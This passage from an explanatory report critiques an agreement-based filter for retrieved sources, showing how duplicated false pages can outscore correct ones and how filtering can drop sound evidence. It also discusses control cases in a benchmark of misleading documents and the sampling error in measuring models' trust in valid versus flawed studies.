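The guarantee assumes that sources make their mistakes independently, but copies repeat the mistakes of the original. In the invented web described earlier, four pages correctly give the drug's effect as 9 minutes, while a blog and five reprints give 19. If the two sides disagree on every claim and each supports half of the claims, two pages on the same side score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and two on opposite sides score 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Averaged over its nine peers, a correct page gets −0.17 and a copy of the blog gets +0.06, so the filter would favour the wrong pages.

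Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend removing near-duplicates first. That works for reprints, but it is harder when six sites have rewritten the same story in their own words. They also accept that if ten sources agree and one contradicts them, the method has no basis for preferring the one, so it would reject a correction that appears in a single source. Their remedy is to give more weight to reputable sources, which brings in outside judgement.

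The main experiment couldn't expose this weakness because its four faithful sources were all paraphrases of one passage, so the largest group of copies happened to be true. A harder test would include four paraphrases of the false article and only two independent correct sources.

### Testing the fix on good evidence

Source filtering can also discard sound evidence. In the main experiment, the short correct source averaged 0.04 on one set of questions and 0.05 on the other, below the cut-off of 0.06. On a subset of 300 questions, the filtered system gave no answer 35 times, while the plain summary always gave one. Both drawbacks are small compared with the gain in accuracy, but filtering would bring no gain in a collection without bad sources.

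Every test of a fix needs cases in which the right response is to trust the evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026), which tests research agents on misleading documents, includes such cases as a control. One of its instructions is to cross-check any directly stated answer against the underlying records. In the control, the documents that state an answer directly are correct, so the evaluator can see whether the extra checking reduces accuracy.

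The same rule applies to prompts that ask for scepticism, such as the checklist that also lowered some models' trust in valid statistics. Measuring the gap between reliance on sound studies and reliance on flawed ones takes a large sample. With 100 planted cases, the change in the gap from 50 to 47 points has a margin of error of about 16 points, so a modest improvement in judgement is still possible. The fall from 90% to 62% in the use of sound studies is much too large to be due to chance.
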